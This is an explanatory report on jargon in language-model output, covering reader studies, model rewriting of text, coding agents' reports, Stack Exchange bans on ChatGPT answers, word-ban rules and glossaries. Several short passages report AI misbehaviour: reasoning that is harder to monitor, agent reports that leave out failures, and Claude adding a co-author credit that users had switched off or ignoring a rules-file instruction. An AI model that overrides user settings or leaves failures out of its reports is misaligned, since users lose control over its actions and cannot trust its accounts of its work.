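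Companies have since reported similar concerns about newer models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Davies and Bearman add that Anthropic raised concerns about Mythos 5.1 too, although unfaithful reasoning has become less common in the company's more powerful models. Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier Gemini models but still describes its reasoning as legible. The companies use different definitions and tests, so their reports can't show whose reasoning text is most readable.

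## What unfamiliar terms do to readers

Most experiments on jargon used text written by people, usually about science or for the workplace. Their results should partly apply to text written by language models, because an unfamiliar term causes much the same difficulty whether a person or a model wrote it. But many of them measured only how easy the text felt or how much readers trusted it, and didn't test what readers had understood.

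### Science passages with and without jargon

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) had 650 American adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and three-dimensional bioprinting. About half read versions with ten technical terms or acronyms in each paragraph. The others read versions that replaced the jargon with short explanations in simpler words. Some of those who got the jargon could see these same explanations by moving the mouse over a term, so they had access to the same information as the readers of the plain version.

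After each paragraph, participants rated how easy it had been to process, using statements such as "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me". On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it. Definitions made no detectable difference to these ratings. This is partly due to the measure, because a definition can explain a term without making it feel familiar. Some readers may also not have moved the mouse to see the definitions.

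The researchers then estimated how much easier reading reduced resistance to the message, which they measured with statements such as "The scientific messages were not very credible":

effect on resistance = effect of plain wording on ease × effect of ease on resistance = 0.70 × (−0.29) ≈ −0.2

Bullock and colleagues extended this chain to estimate that plain wording lowered perceived risk by 0.11 points and raised support for the technologies by 0.08 points, both small changes on a seven-point scale. They describe the effects as large because their statistical models explain about 20% of the variation in perceived risk and support. But that figure includes all the differences in how much readers resisted the message, most of which had nothing to do with jargon. The researchers also accept that they can't be sure about cause and effect. Someone who already disliked self-driving cars, for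 example, may have found the paragraph harder to read.

Definitions raised support by 0.22 points, so they may be worth adding even if they don't make a text feel easier.

In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), Hillary Shulman and the same colleagues studied interest in science. Participants who read jargon identified less with the science community, and in turn reported less interest in science and felt that they understood it less. This paper has the same researchers, the same number of participants and at least two of the same topics as the 2019 paper, so both probably describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

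In an Ohio State University article, Shulman says the work shows that defining terms isn't enough. The results support her on how readers feel about a text. But the 2019 paper states that the researchers didn't directly measure comprehension, and a reader's sense of having understood is only an estimate of it. A definition might help someone answer a question correctly without making the paragraph more pleasant to read.

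### An email at a new job

Olivia Bullock of the University of Florida and Tiffany Bisbey of George Washington University later studied jargon at work. *Workplace Jargon Hurts Employee Morale, Collaboration, Study Finds* (Hamilton, 2025) describes their experiment, in which nearly 2,000 people imagined that they had just started a job and received an email with important directions. Half read a version with terms such as "intranets" and "EFT" payments, and the other half read the same message in plainer language.

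People who received the email with jargon found it harder to process and felt less confident. They also said they would be less likely to ask for help or to share the information with colleagues. Older participants had more trouble with the jargon than younger ones but were more inclined to ask what it meant.

In the tangram experiments, overhearers understood less than matchers, who could ask the director to explain. New employees can ask too, but if jargon makes them reluctant to, they are not much better off than overhearers. But participants in the jargon experiment predicted what they would do in an imaginary job, and real employees who need to get paid might well ask what "EFT" means. Hamilton also gives no figures for the size of the effects.

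Asking a chatbot what a term means is probably less embarrassing than asking a new boss, so this reluctance may matter less when a user talks directly to a model. It could matter more when a colleague passes on a model's text. To ask about a term, the reader has to admit to the colleague that they didn't understand it, and the colleague may not know what it means either.

Bullock advises always reducing jargon because its benefits don't outweigh its drawbacks. The experiment supports this for messages to newcomers, but it couldn't measure the benefits because no participant had to do a job in which the terms would save time.

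### Precise terms and empty phrases

Readers who don't know "EFT" can look it up and learn that it stands for electronic funds transfer. Hamilton's article opens with a different kind of jargon, a request to "touch base offline to align our bandwidth on this workflow". Looking up each of those words doesn't help readers much in working out what the speaker wants people to do.

According to The Washington Times (2026), Cornell University researcher Shane Littrell developed a scale that measures how receptive people are to corporate language without clear content. He developed it in four studies with more than 1,000 workers in the United States and Canada, using realistic-sounding corporate text the researchers had generated. His definition of such language covers buzzwords that seem insightful but mislead, and excludes professional terms that make communication clearer.

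People who were more receptive to empty language tended to score lower on analytic thinking and make worse decisions in work-related tests. They also tended to be more satisfied with their jobs and to find company mission statements more inspiring. The headline of HCAMag's article about the study, *Corporate jargon is eroding decision-making, fuelling disengagement*, goes beyond this evidence. The correlation between receptiveness to empty language and poor decisions doesn't show that reading buzzwords makes anyone's decisions worse. People who analyse statements less carefully may be easier to impress and also make poorer decisions.

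Readers can tell precise jargon from empty jargon by asking what would make the sentence false. "We pay by EFT" is false if the company sends cheques, but it's hard to say what would show that a team had failed to align its bandwidth. Among the terms that models use, "gated on" passes this test, because a task either has to wait for a condition or doesn't. "Load-bearing" can pass when it describes a line of code but often fails when it describes a paragraph, and "chronoarithmics" always fails. Defining a precise term can help readers, but defining an empty one may only add more empty words.

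Readers may not notice that they have missed something. In nine experiments with 6,698 people, *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) found that jargon could make an explanation more satisfying even while making it harder to understand. People assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in the explanation. For example, if an agent reports that a program stopped "because of a fleet-storm collapse", a reader might accept this as a cause without knowing what happened.

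### Plain-language rewriting by models

Language models can also replace jargon with plainer words, and several experiments have tested how well people understand the result. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), one of the most recent, used summaries of medical research. Fifty American adults without medical training each read three summaries by experts. For three other studies, they first asked a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least three questions about each abstract, then read a new summary that took their questions into account. They averaged 9.03 out of 12 on comprehension questions about the experts' summaries and 9.83 on the personalised ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

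Something other than the plainer wording may have helped. Participants discussed the research with a chatbot before they read its summary. They also always read the experts' summaries first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the personalised ones. Only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first stage finished the study, and those who found the task hardest may have dropped out.

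*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) better isolates the effect of rewriting. The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, versions rewritten by Google's Gemini, or both. They excluded people with a background in the subject they would read about. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions, written by people who had not seen Gemini's versions. Readers of the original texts answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and readers of the rewritten texts answered 48.2% correctly. Guessing would give 20%. For biomedical research articles, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. The overall gain was about the same when readers could not look back at the text.

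In a third experiment, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*) had 150 people without medical training read research summaries written by people or by language models. The readers rated both kinds about equally but answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. The models' summaries had scored as easier on standard readability formulas, which rely on features such as sentence length.

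| Study | What readers compared | Comprehension test | Readers' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues | Specialist texts and Gemini's rewritten versions | Better with the rewritten versions | Rewritten versions easier |
| Guo and colleagues | Summaries by people and by models | Better with the human-written summaries | About the same |
| Chan and colleagues | Experts' summaries and personalised summaries after a chat | Better with the personalised summaries | Personalised summaries better |

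These results are compatible. Gemini's output was compared with text for specialists, while the output of the models in the study by Guo and colleagues was compared with text that people had written for the public. Chan and colleagues also used a newer model and let readers ask about what they didn't understand.

### What gets lost in a simpler version

The passage with the largest gain in the Google trial, 38 percentage points on one question, is about a disease that combines emphysema with lung scarring. Gemini's version explains terms such as "fibrosis", which makes it about a quarter longer than the original. It also changes "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify the disease more often, to "becoming more common". The question was about what happens to patients' lungs, so a reader could answer it correctly and still be misled about whether the disease is becoming more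 common.

To prevent such changes, Google developed its rewriting instructions using another Gemini model, which split each text into claims, looked for them in the rewritten version, and penalised any loss or distortion. Participants still did worse on some questions after reading the simplified text. Guidroz and colleagues can't say whether those declines were due to chance or to distorted information.

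An explanation of a term also adds information that wasn't in the source, so nobody can check it against the source. Chan and colleagues ran a separate automatic test on summaries by five models. The research abstract supported 97.6% of the simplified claims in GPT-5.2's summaries when the model had no profile of the reader, and 95.2% when it had one. The researchers could verify 64.2% of the explanations it added without a profile against five excerpts from the medical literature, and 50.9% of those it added with one. The rest may still have been correct, since five excerpts can't cover everything.

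General words can also be too vague. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields found a model's version more helpful for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But according to the paper, replacing terms such as "NP-hard" with generic paraphrases makes a text less precise. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem both quickly and exactly. "Very difficult" is easier to read, but it could also describe a problem that a computer solves in a second. The readers only judged which version helped them more and did not take a test, so they may not have noticed the loss of precision.

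### Felt ease, trust and tested understanding

These experiments measured how many questions readers could answer, how easy the text felt, and how much readers trusted it. A change in wording can affect one of these without affecting the others. In the Google trial, readers became more confident about simplified texts on biology and literature, but Guidroz and colleagues list gains in accuracy only for the other four subjects. They conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension.

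Chan and colleagues found no correlation between readers' ratings of the summaries and their test scores, but Guo and colleagues found that readers who rated a summary more highly tended to score slightly better. Chan and colleagues had only 50 participants, so they could easily have missed such a weak relationship. Ratings might therefore reflect understanding, but far too weakly to replace a test.

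Plain language may also have drawbacks. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, describe two concerns from earlier research. Readers may overestimate how well they understand the subject, which psychologists call the easiness effect, and they may think the author less expert. But Bullock and colleagues estimated that plain wording makes readers resist a message less, and their measure of resistance included doubts about its credibility. Plain wording could therefore also make readers less resistant to false statements.

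### Tests of agents' reports

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people understand a coding agent's clipped, technical report better after someone rewrites it in plain English. The closest evidence comes from studies of what the reports contain and how people check an agent's work.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, had language models, rather than people, answer 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, for example what had failed or what risks remained. These models scored 92.7% with the full record of the work but 52.0% with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly. In one case, an agent had found that changing a password could cause a server error in certain setups, but its progress reports didn't convey this.

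More often, a report mentioned something without enough detail. One agent wrote two test scripts with different purposes, but its report mentioned only a fake "psql" test. A reader who knew that psql is a program for working with databases still wouldn't know that there were two scripts. Two human annotators attributed more than half of the missing information to this kind of gap. Rewriting the reports with access to the full record improved the score by about eight percentage points without making them longer, so length alone does not explain the problem.

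A report can't mention every step, and most readers wouldn't want it to. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that reports mentioned about one action in eleven across 5,851 sessions with coding agents. The share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so leaving out many steps is not by itself a sign of trouble.

The studies with human participants suggest that people can feel well informed and still miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants often missed them while feeling highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that stated what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display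 had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Plain English could also make people more confident without making them more accurate, so a test of it should count the errors people catch as well as ask which version they prefer.

### An experiment on report style

Researchers could take 20 finished coding jobs and write two versions of the report on each, one in the agent's usual style and one in plain English. An engineer who knows the project could check that both versions contain the same facts. For ten of the jobs, the researchers would add the same false statement to both versions, such as a claim that a test passed when the log shows it failed. For each job, readers would get the code, the log, and one version of the report, and decide whether the report was accurate.

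A reader who distrusts everything would catch every false report, so the score should also count false alarms:

score = share of false reports flagged − share of accurate reports flagged

Someone who flags all 20 reports scores 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who flags eight of the ten false reports and three of the ten accurate ones scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Half of the readers would be used to the style of coding agents and half would be new to it. Regular users may also be better programmers, so the researchers should recruit people who don't use agents and randomly choose half of them to work with one for several weeks before the test. If plain English raised the new readers' score from 0.3 to 0.5 but left the practised readers at 0.5, practice would seem to be enough to overcome the difficulty of the style. If both groups improved, the style would be making even practised readers miss errors.

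The researchers should also record how long people take and how confident they feel, because the plain version will usually be longer. A third version could keep the agent's style but add details that the other two leave out. If this version helped readers catch more errors than the plain one did, developers would have more reason to work on what agents report than on how they word it.

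## Bans on words and machine text, and the alternatives

A plain-English rewrite helps the person who asked for it, but a website that receives thousands of machine-written posts can't rewrite them all. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow banned answers generated by the model. The ban applied to machine-written text regardless of the words in it.

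Stack Overflow's moderators objected to ChatGPT answers because they were often wrong, not because of their style. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* quotes them as saying that the answers were often incorrect but "typically look like they might be good" and were very easy to produce. Someone with expertise had to read each one closely to find the mistakes. According to The Decoder's *stack overflow bans chatgpt posts for incorrect content*, the moderators described thousands of such answers, and the ban covered everything on the site except the text in which users introduce themselves.

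The rule banned answers written by ChatGPT, even correct ones, so moderators no longer had to check whether an answer was right. They instead had to work out whether a model had written it, which can also be difficult.

### Marker words on 170 other sites

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to parenting. Moderators of many other sites in the network announced similar rules over the following weeks. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) counted marker words in 3.8 million answers posted on 170 of the network's sites between January 2019 and March 2024. Liu left out Stack Overflow, the site with the best-known ban, because it would have dominated the averages.

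Liu used a fixed list of 56 words, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore", from earlier studies of chatbot vocabulary. From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. The frequency of ordinary words also changes over time, so Liu made 1,000 control lists by replacing each of the 56 words with a random word of similar frequency. The control list that rose the most ended about 7% above its trend. "Ensure" accounted for a good part of the rise, but without it the other words still rose by 10%, more than any control list. "Delve" didn't become more common on these sites.

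The rise was very uneven. Liu ranked the sites by how many of their answers from before ChatGPT someone had edited within 30 days of posting, then compared the change in marker words with the change in control words. Suppose marker words became 35% more common on a group of sites and control words became 5% more common. The relative rise is:

1.35 ÷ 1.05 − 1 ≈ 29%

Liu's estimate was also about 29% for the least edited third of sites. On the most edited third, marker words did not rise relative to the controls.

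### Why these counts don't measure the ban

Liu's data can't show what effect the rules had, because they include neither sites without a rule nor the date each site adopted one. Without any rules, the 14% might have been 30%, or still 14%. Where marker words didn't become more common, people may have obeyed a rule, moderators may have deleted answers that broke it, or few people may have wanted to use ChatGPT.

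Deleted answers are missing from the data, but Liu identified some by comparing copies of the archive from September 2023 and April 2024. Of the answers that disappeared between the two copies, 1,867 dated from after ChatGPT's release. On sites with a lot of code, these used marker words at nearly twice the rate of the answers that stayed. That would fit moderators removing suspected machine text, but there were too few of these answers to affect the overall figures, and the comparison misses anything moderators deleted before September 2023.

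Editing habits may not cause the difference between sites either. They were the best predictor among the 15 site traits that Liu tested, explaining 17 to 18% of the variation, while no other trait explained more than 4%. But Liu had planned to study a different trait, the amount of code in a site's questions, and found the link with editing only in this broader search. The link held up when Liu repeated the search on random halves of the sites, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show why the link exists.

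Liu's data largely rule out the simplest explanation, that editors removed the marker words, because the difference between sites was even larger among unedited answers. The data also give little support to the idea that people avoid posting machine text where others are likely to correct it. The difference followed how often people edited their own answers, and edits by others added little to the prediction.

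Liu is left with three possible explanations. First, people who keep revising their own answers may have less use for generated text. Second, the least edited sites are mostly small technology and product-support forums, such as those for Magento and Monero, where people write an answer once to solve a specific problem. ChatGPT may have been more useful or more welcome there. Third, moderators on heavily edited sites may have deleted more machine text early on, though the limited evidence on deletions points the other way. In the first two cases, the amount of editing reflects who uses a site or what it is for, so encouraging more editing wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of machine-written answers.

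### A comparison with Reddit

*Unraveling the Impact* tries to measure the effect of the ban on Stack Overflow. It compares answers there with answers on AskProgramming, a Reddit forum, using the same difference-in-differences method as the experiment with puzzle teams. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex relative to those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. The study found no detectable effect on the questions themselves, but people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

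The main difficulty is that the ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release. Almost all the data from before the ban is also from before ChatGPT, so the comparison includes every other way ChatGPT affected the two sites differently. For example, people with easy questions may have started asking ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow. There would then have been fewer posts even without a ban, and the remaining questions would have needed longer answers. Longer answers could also be a sign that people were breaking the ban. Liu cites a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions were longer than the accepted human answers and that about half contained incorrect information.

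The researchers also looked at Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and ran an experiment in which 440 people responded to a scenario. Participants tried harder to show what they knew when the site in the scenario restricted AI content. This experiment avoids the problem of timing and gives a plausible reason for longer answers, though people may behave differently in an imagined situation. If the result holds on real sites, a ban on machine text also changes how people who obey it write.

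### Users' rules against words

Individual users can forbid words as well. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and many users have added rules against "load-bearing". Jadhav writes that the model reads these rules but does not follow them. He also mentions reports that, in several cases, users turned off the setting that credits Claude as a co-author of a code change, and the model then wrote the credit itself.

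The forum post *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a more dangerous failure. A user's rules file forbade peanuts in recipes and required pumpkin seeds instead. While working on a cookie recipe, Claude opened the file and then immediately used peanuts. Claude had both the instruction and an alternative in the conversation, so the lack of either can't explain the mistake.

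Such reports probably make rules look less effective than they are, because people have less reason to post about a rule that works. Researchers have to give the same instruction many times to find out how often models break it.

### How often models break a word ban

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model answered each prompt 16 times with an added instruction not to use the obvious word. Rana also calculated how likely the model was to give that word without the instruction. If *P* is this probability, the following formula approximates the chance that the model breaks the rule:

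chance of using the forbidden word = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × *P*))

For a word with a probability of 0.5, this gives about 17%. In the actual answers, the model used the forbidden word 5% of the time when *P* was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when *P* was at least 0.8. The instruction therefore helped even with words the model would otherwise have used at least 80% of the time, but it often failed.

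Leaving out "Paris" is unusually hard when the answer must be one word and no other word is right. A coding agent that can't write "load-bearing" has plenty of alternatives, but a long report has many places where the word could appear. If a rule cut the chance to 1% in each of 100 places, the word would still appear at least once in about 63% of reports (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). A user who saw it would reasonably think the rule had failed, even if it had prevented most uses.

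Telling a model not to use a word can also make it more likely to use that word. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model broke the rule and in 13% of those where it obeyed. Rana therefore suggests writing rules that don't mention the forbidden word, but did not test whether they work better. In most failures, the instruction made the word less likely, but not by enough to keep the model from using it.

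### Synonyms and understanding in Taboo

A rule can remove a word and still leave a description that nobody understands. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested this with Taboo, a game where players describe a word without using it or any of several closely related words. They gave 194 Italian cards to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and had people guess the words from some of the descriptions.

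The researchers enforced the ban either by listing the forbidden words in the prompt or by blocking the model from producing them. With Gemma, they also tried weakening the internal activity associated with those words.

| Method used by Candussio and colleagues | Gemma's descriptions that followed the rules | Descriptions from which people guessed the word (both models) |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34% | not reported |
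| Forbidden words listed in the prompt | 91% | 23% |
| Forbidden words blocked | 96–99% | 38% |
| Internal activity weakened (Gemma only) | 56% | 31% |

Blocking words seems to have produced better descriptions than giving the model a list of banned words. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushes a model towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while a model given a list becomes too cautious and says little. But the difference could be due to chance, since the percentages are consistent with 24 correct guesses out of 63 for blocking and 15 out of 64 for the list. The study also has no guesses for descriptions written without a ban, so it can't show how much the ban reduced understanding.

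When given a list, gpt-oss followed the rules on 97% of cards with reasoning and 72% without it. About 82% of people's spontaneous spoken descriptions avoided both the forbidden words and related forms, a lower share than Gemma achieved with a list. Other people still guessed the word from 95% of the descriptions, so a good description evidently depended on much more than avoiding forbidden words.

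The researchers expected models to replace blocked words with synonyms or paraphrases, but they didn't count how often this happened. They did find that gpt-oss sometimes used the word that players were supposed to guess, which the instructions hadn't explicitly forbidden. In most cases, it did so more often when the forbidden words were blocked.

Automatic blocking can also remove far too much. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". The stricter of the two blocking methods treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words and blocked 2,171 words and word pieces, including common prepositions.

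### Hiding a word without explaining it

The programmer Johanna Larsson has published a script that replaces Claude's favourite words every time they appear on the user's screen. Larsson's *How to stop Claude from saying load-bearing* explains that the script changes "load-bearing" to "cooked" and "seam" to "whatchamacallit". The script is a joke, but it also shows the strongest objection to word bans, which is that a reader who didn't understand which seam Claude meant still won't understand after the word is replaced.

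A writer can follow a ban on a word without making the text clearer. Suppose an agent reports that a check in a program is "load-bearing". If that word is banned, the agent might call the check "critical" instead, which is more familiar but less specific. "If you delete this check, people can log in with expired passwords" would tell the reader much more, but the ban doesn't require it. Similarly, a researcher who deletes "delve" from a chatbot's draft may leave the rest unchanged.

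On a site like Stack Overflow, such changes could do some harm. Someone who tells ChatGPT to avoid "ensure" and "crucial" can post the same wrong answer with fewer signs that a model wrote it. People use these words too, so they are weak evidence about any single answer, but they may prompt a moderator to look more closely.

Some bans make text clearer because the writer can't easily obey them without adding information. An agent that may not write "A → B" has to choose a verb, and a reader who sees "A causes B" no longer has to guess what the arrow means. A rule against unexplained abbreviations works in a similar way. But a writer can obey a ban on "load-bearing" by using another vague word. That ban may still be worth having for a user who is tired of the expression, as long as nobody takes the expression's absence as a sign that the report is clear.

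### Glossaries that grow through use

Software teams had a way to agree on vocabulary long before coding agents. In *Your agent keeps using that word*, Traub applies the idea of ubiquitous language from Eric Evans's 2003 book *Domain-Driven Design*. Programmers and the people who know the business agree on terms and use them in both conversation and code. Traub stresses that the team builds this language together through use, rather than having a glossary imposed on it.

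The same customer can be a "consignee" to the warehouse, which needs a delivery address, and a "debtor" to the finance department, which needs payment terms. If a user tells an agent to "handle the customer's order", the agent has to guess which meaning applies. Traub recommends writing down a definition after each such misunderstanding, in a file that the agent reads. Each part of the business should have its own glossary.

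His sample glossaries also list words to avoid. For example, the agent should write "consignee" instead of "customer", "buyer" or "user". Each prohibition comes with a replacement and a definition.

Traub also describes a version in which an AI model points out ambiguous terms and proposes definitions, which a person must approve before the team uses them. This approval serves the same purpose as the matcher's "okay" in the tangram game.

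The evidence for glossaries comes from practitioners. Matt Pocock, who built a tool that collects a project's terms, read an agent's reasoning and found that the glossary made its work match the plan better and its text less wordy. Traub also retells a story about a finance agent that confused a "booking" (a revenue term) with a "reservation" (a risk term). Neither is a controlled comparison, and both are about the agent's understanding, not whether a glossary helps people understand the agent's reports. A report in the team's own terms should at least be easier for the team to understand.

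A glossary takes time to agree on and has to change with the project. It can't define in advance a label that an agent makes up during a job, such as "fleet-storm collapse". It also does little for outsiders who don't have a copy. For example, a person waiting for a parcel may not know the word "consignee", even if it is precise in the warehouse.

### Instructions that describe the reader

Developers can also tell a model who will read its text and let it work out which words that person needs. For example, Anthropic's suggested instruction for Fable 5 explains that the final message may be the user's first look at hours of work. The model can apply this even to a label made up during the work, which nobody could have put on a list in advance.

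Anthropic had tried a similar approach with its own staff. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) points out that the company doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt. But the program's source code leaked in March 2026, and *how claude code builds a system prompt* (2026) shows that employees and outside users got different instructions about communication. For employees, Anthropic told the model that "you're writing for a person, not logging to a console" and that users can't see most of its work. For everyone else, it told the model to go straight to the point and "be extra concise".

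The second instruction could encourage the compressed style that users complain about, because leaving out connecting words is an easy way to be concise. But employees' instructions also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, so both sets of instructions encouraged brevity. Anthropic has not published a comparison of the reports the two groups received.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a general guide, recommends telling Claude what to do rather than what not to do, and giving the reason for a rule. Its example of a less effective instruction is "NEVER use ellipses". The version it prefers explains that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Given the reason, a model could also avoid arrows and other symbols that the rule doesn't mention. The guide also says that the style of a prompt may influence the style of the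 answer. Someone who writes to an agent in full sentences may therefore be more likely to get full sentences back.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company has since removed many of its own rules, cutting more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The old prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. The new one tells it to match the "comment density, naming, and idiom" of the surrounding code. The model therefore follows the team's current habits, and nobody has to update a rule when those habits change. But it will presumably copy bad habits too, including obscure names.

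Rules also conflict as they accumulate. Anthropic read records of its own staff's work and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually identified what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning.

None of this shows that describing the reader makes reports easier to understand. Coding tests measure whether programs work, and a model could pass them all while writing unclear summaries. Anthropic says that a short request for brevity works as well as listing every wordy habit, but it gives no figures. Its instruction about the reader also forbids arrow chains and invented labels, so even if reports improve, a developer can't tell whether the description or the prohibitions helped. Testing them separately would show which did. Describing the reader also works only if the developer knows who the reader is, and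 a pull request may have several kinds of reader.

### Asking again

A user who doesn't understand a report can ask the agent to restate it, much as a matcher in the tangram game hesitated until the director added something. Nobody has to predict which words will cause trouble, because the user can point out the problem. In the Google trial described earlier, people understood specialist texts somewhat better after Gemini rewrote them. This offers some support for the method, though those texts were not agents' reports.

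*Focus is the Main Feature* mentions running Opus 5's output through an AI model to make sense of it. A separate model that sees only the agent's report can explain "wedge", but it can only guess what "the deep-link" refers to. The agent that did the work is more likely to have the missing details in its record.

Asking costs little money, but it interrupts the reader, who has to ask again for each obscure passage. It also depends on the reader noticing a problem, and someone who misreads "fleet-storm collapse" without realising it has no reason to ask.

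### Changing the model

Only the developer can remove a habit from the model itself. As Jadhav points out, the correction comes to users in a new model, and until its release they can only complain or write rules. Retraining reaches everyone, including people who have never heard of CLAUDE.md and readers who see only what a colleague forwards. OpenAI's attempt to remove goblin metaphors shows that a company can trace a habit to a reward, but that a newer model may already be in training by then.

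A developer also needs an alternative that can be rewarded. Penalising "load-bearing" would be easy, but the model might learn to write "critical" instead, as it might under a user's rule. Rewarding clear explanations would address the problem, but clarity is much harder to score. In OpenAI's experiment with checkable solutions, the clearer model also solved fewer problems than the one rewarded only for correctness. A penalty on the word would also affect engineers who find it useful, and they couldn't undo it by deleting a rule from a file.
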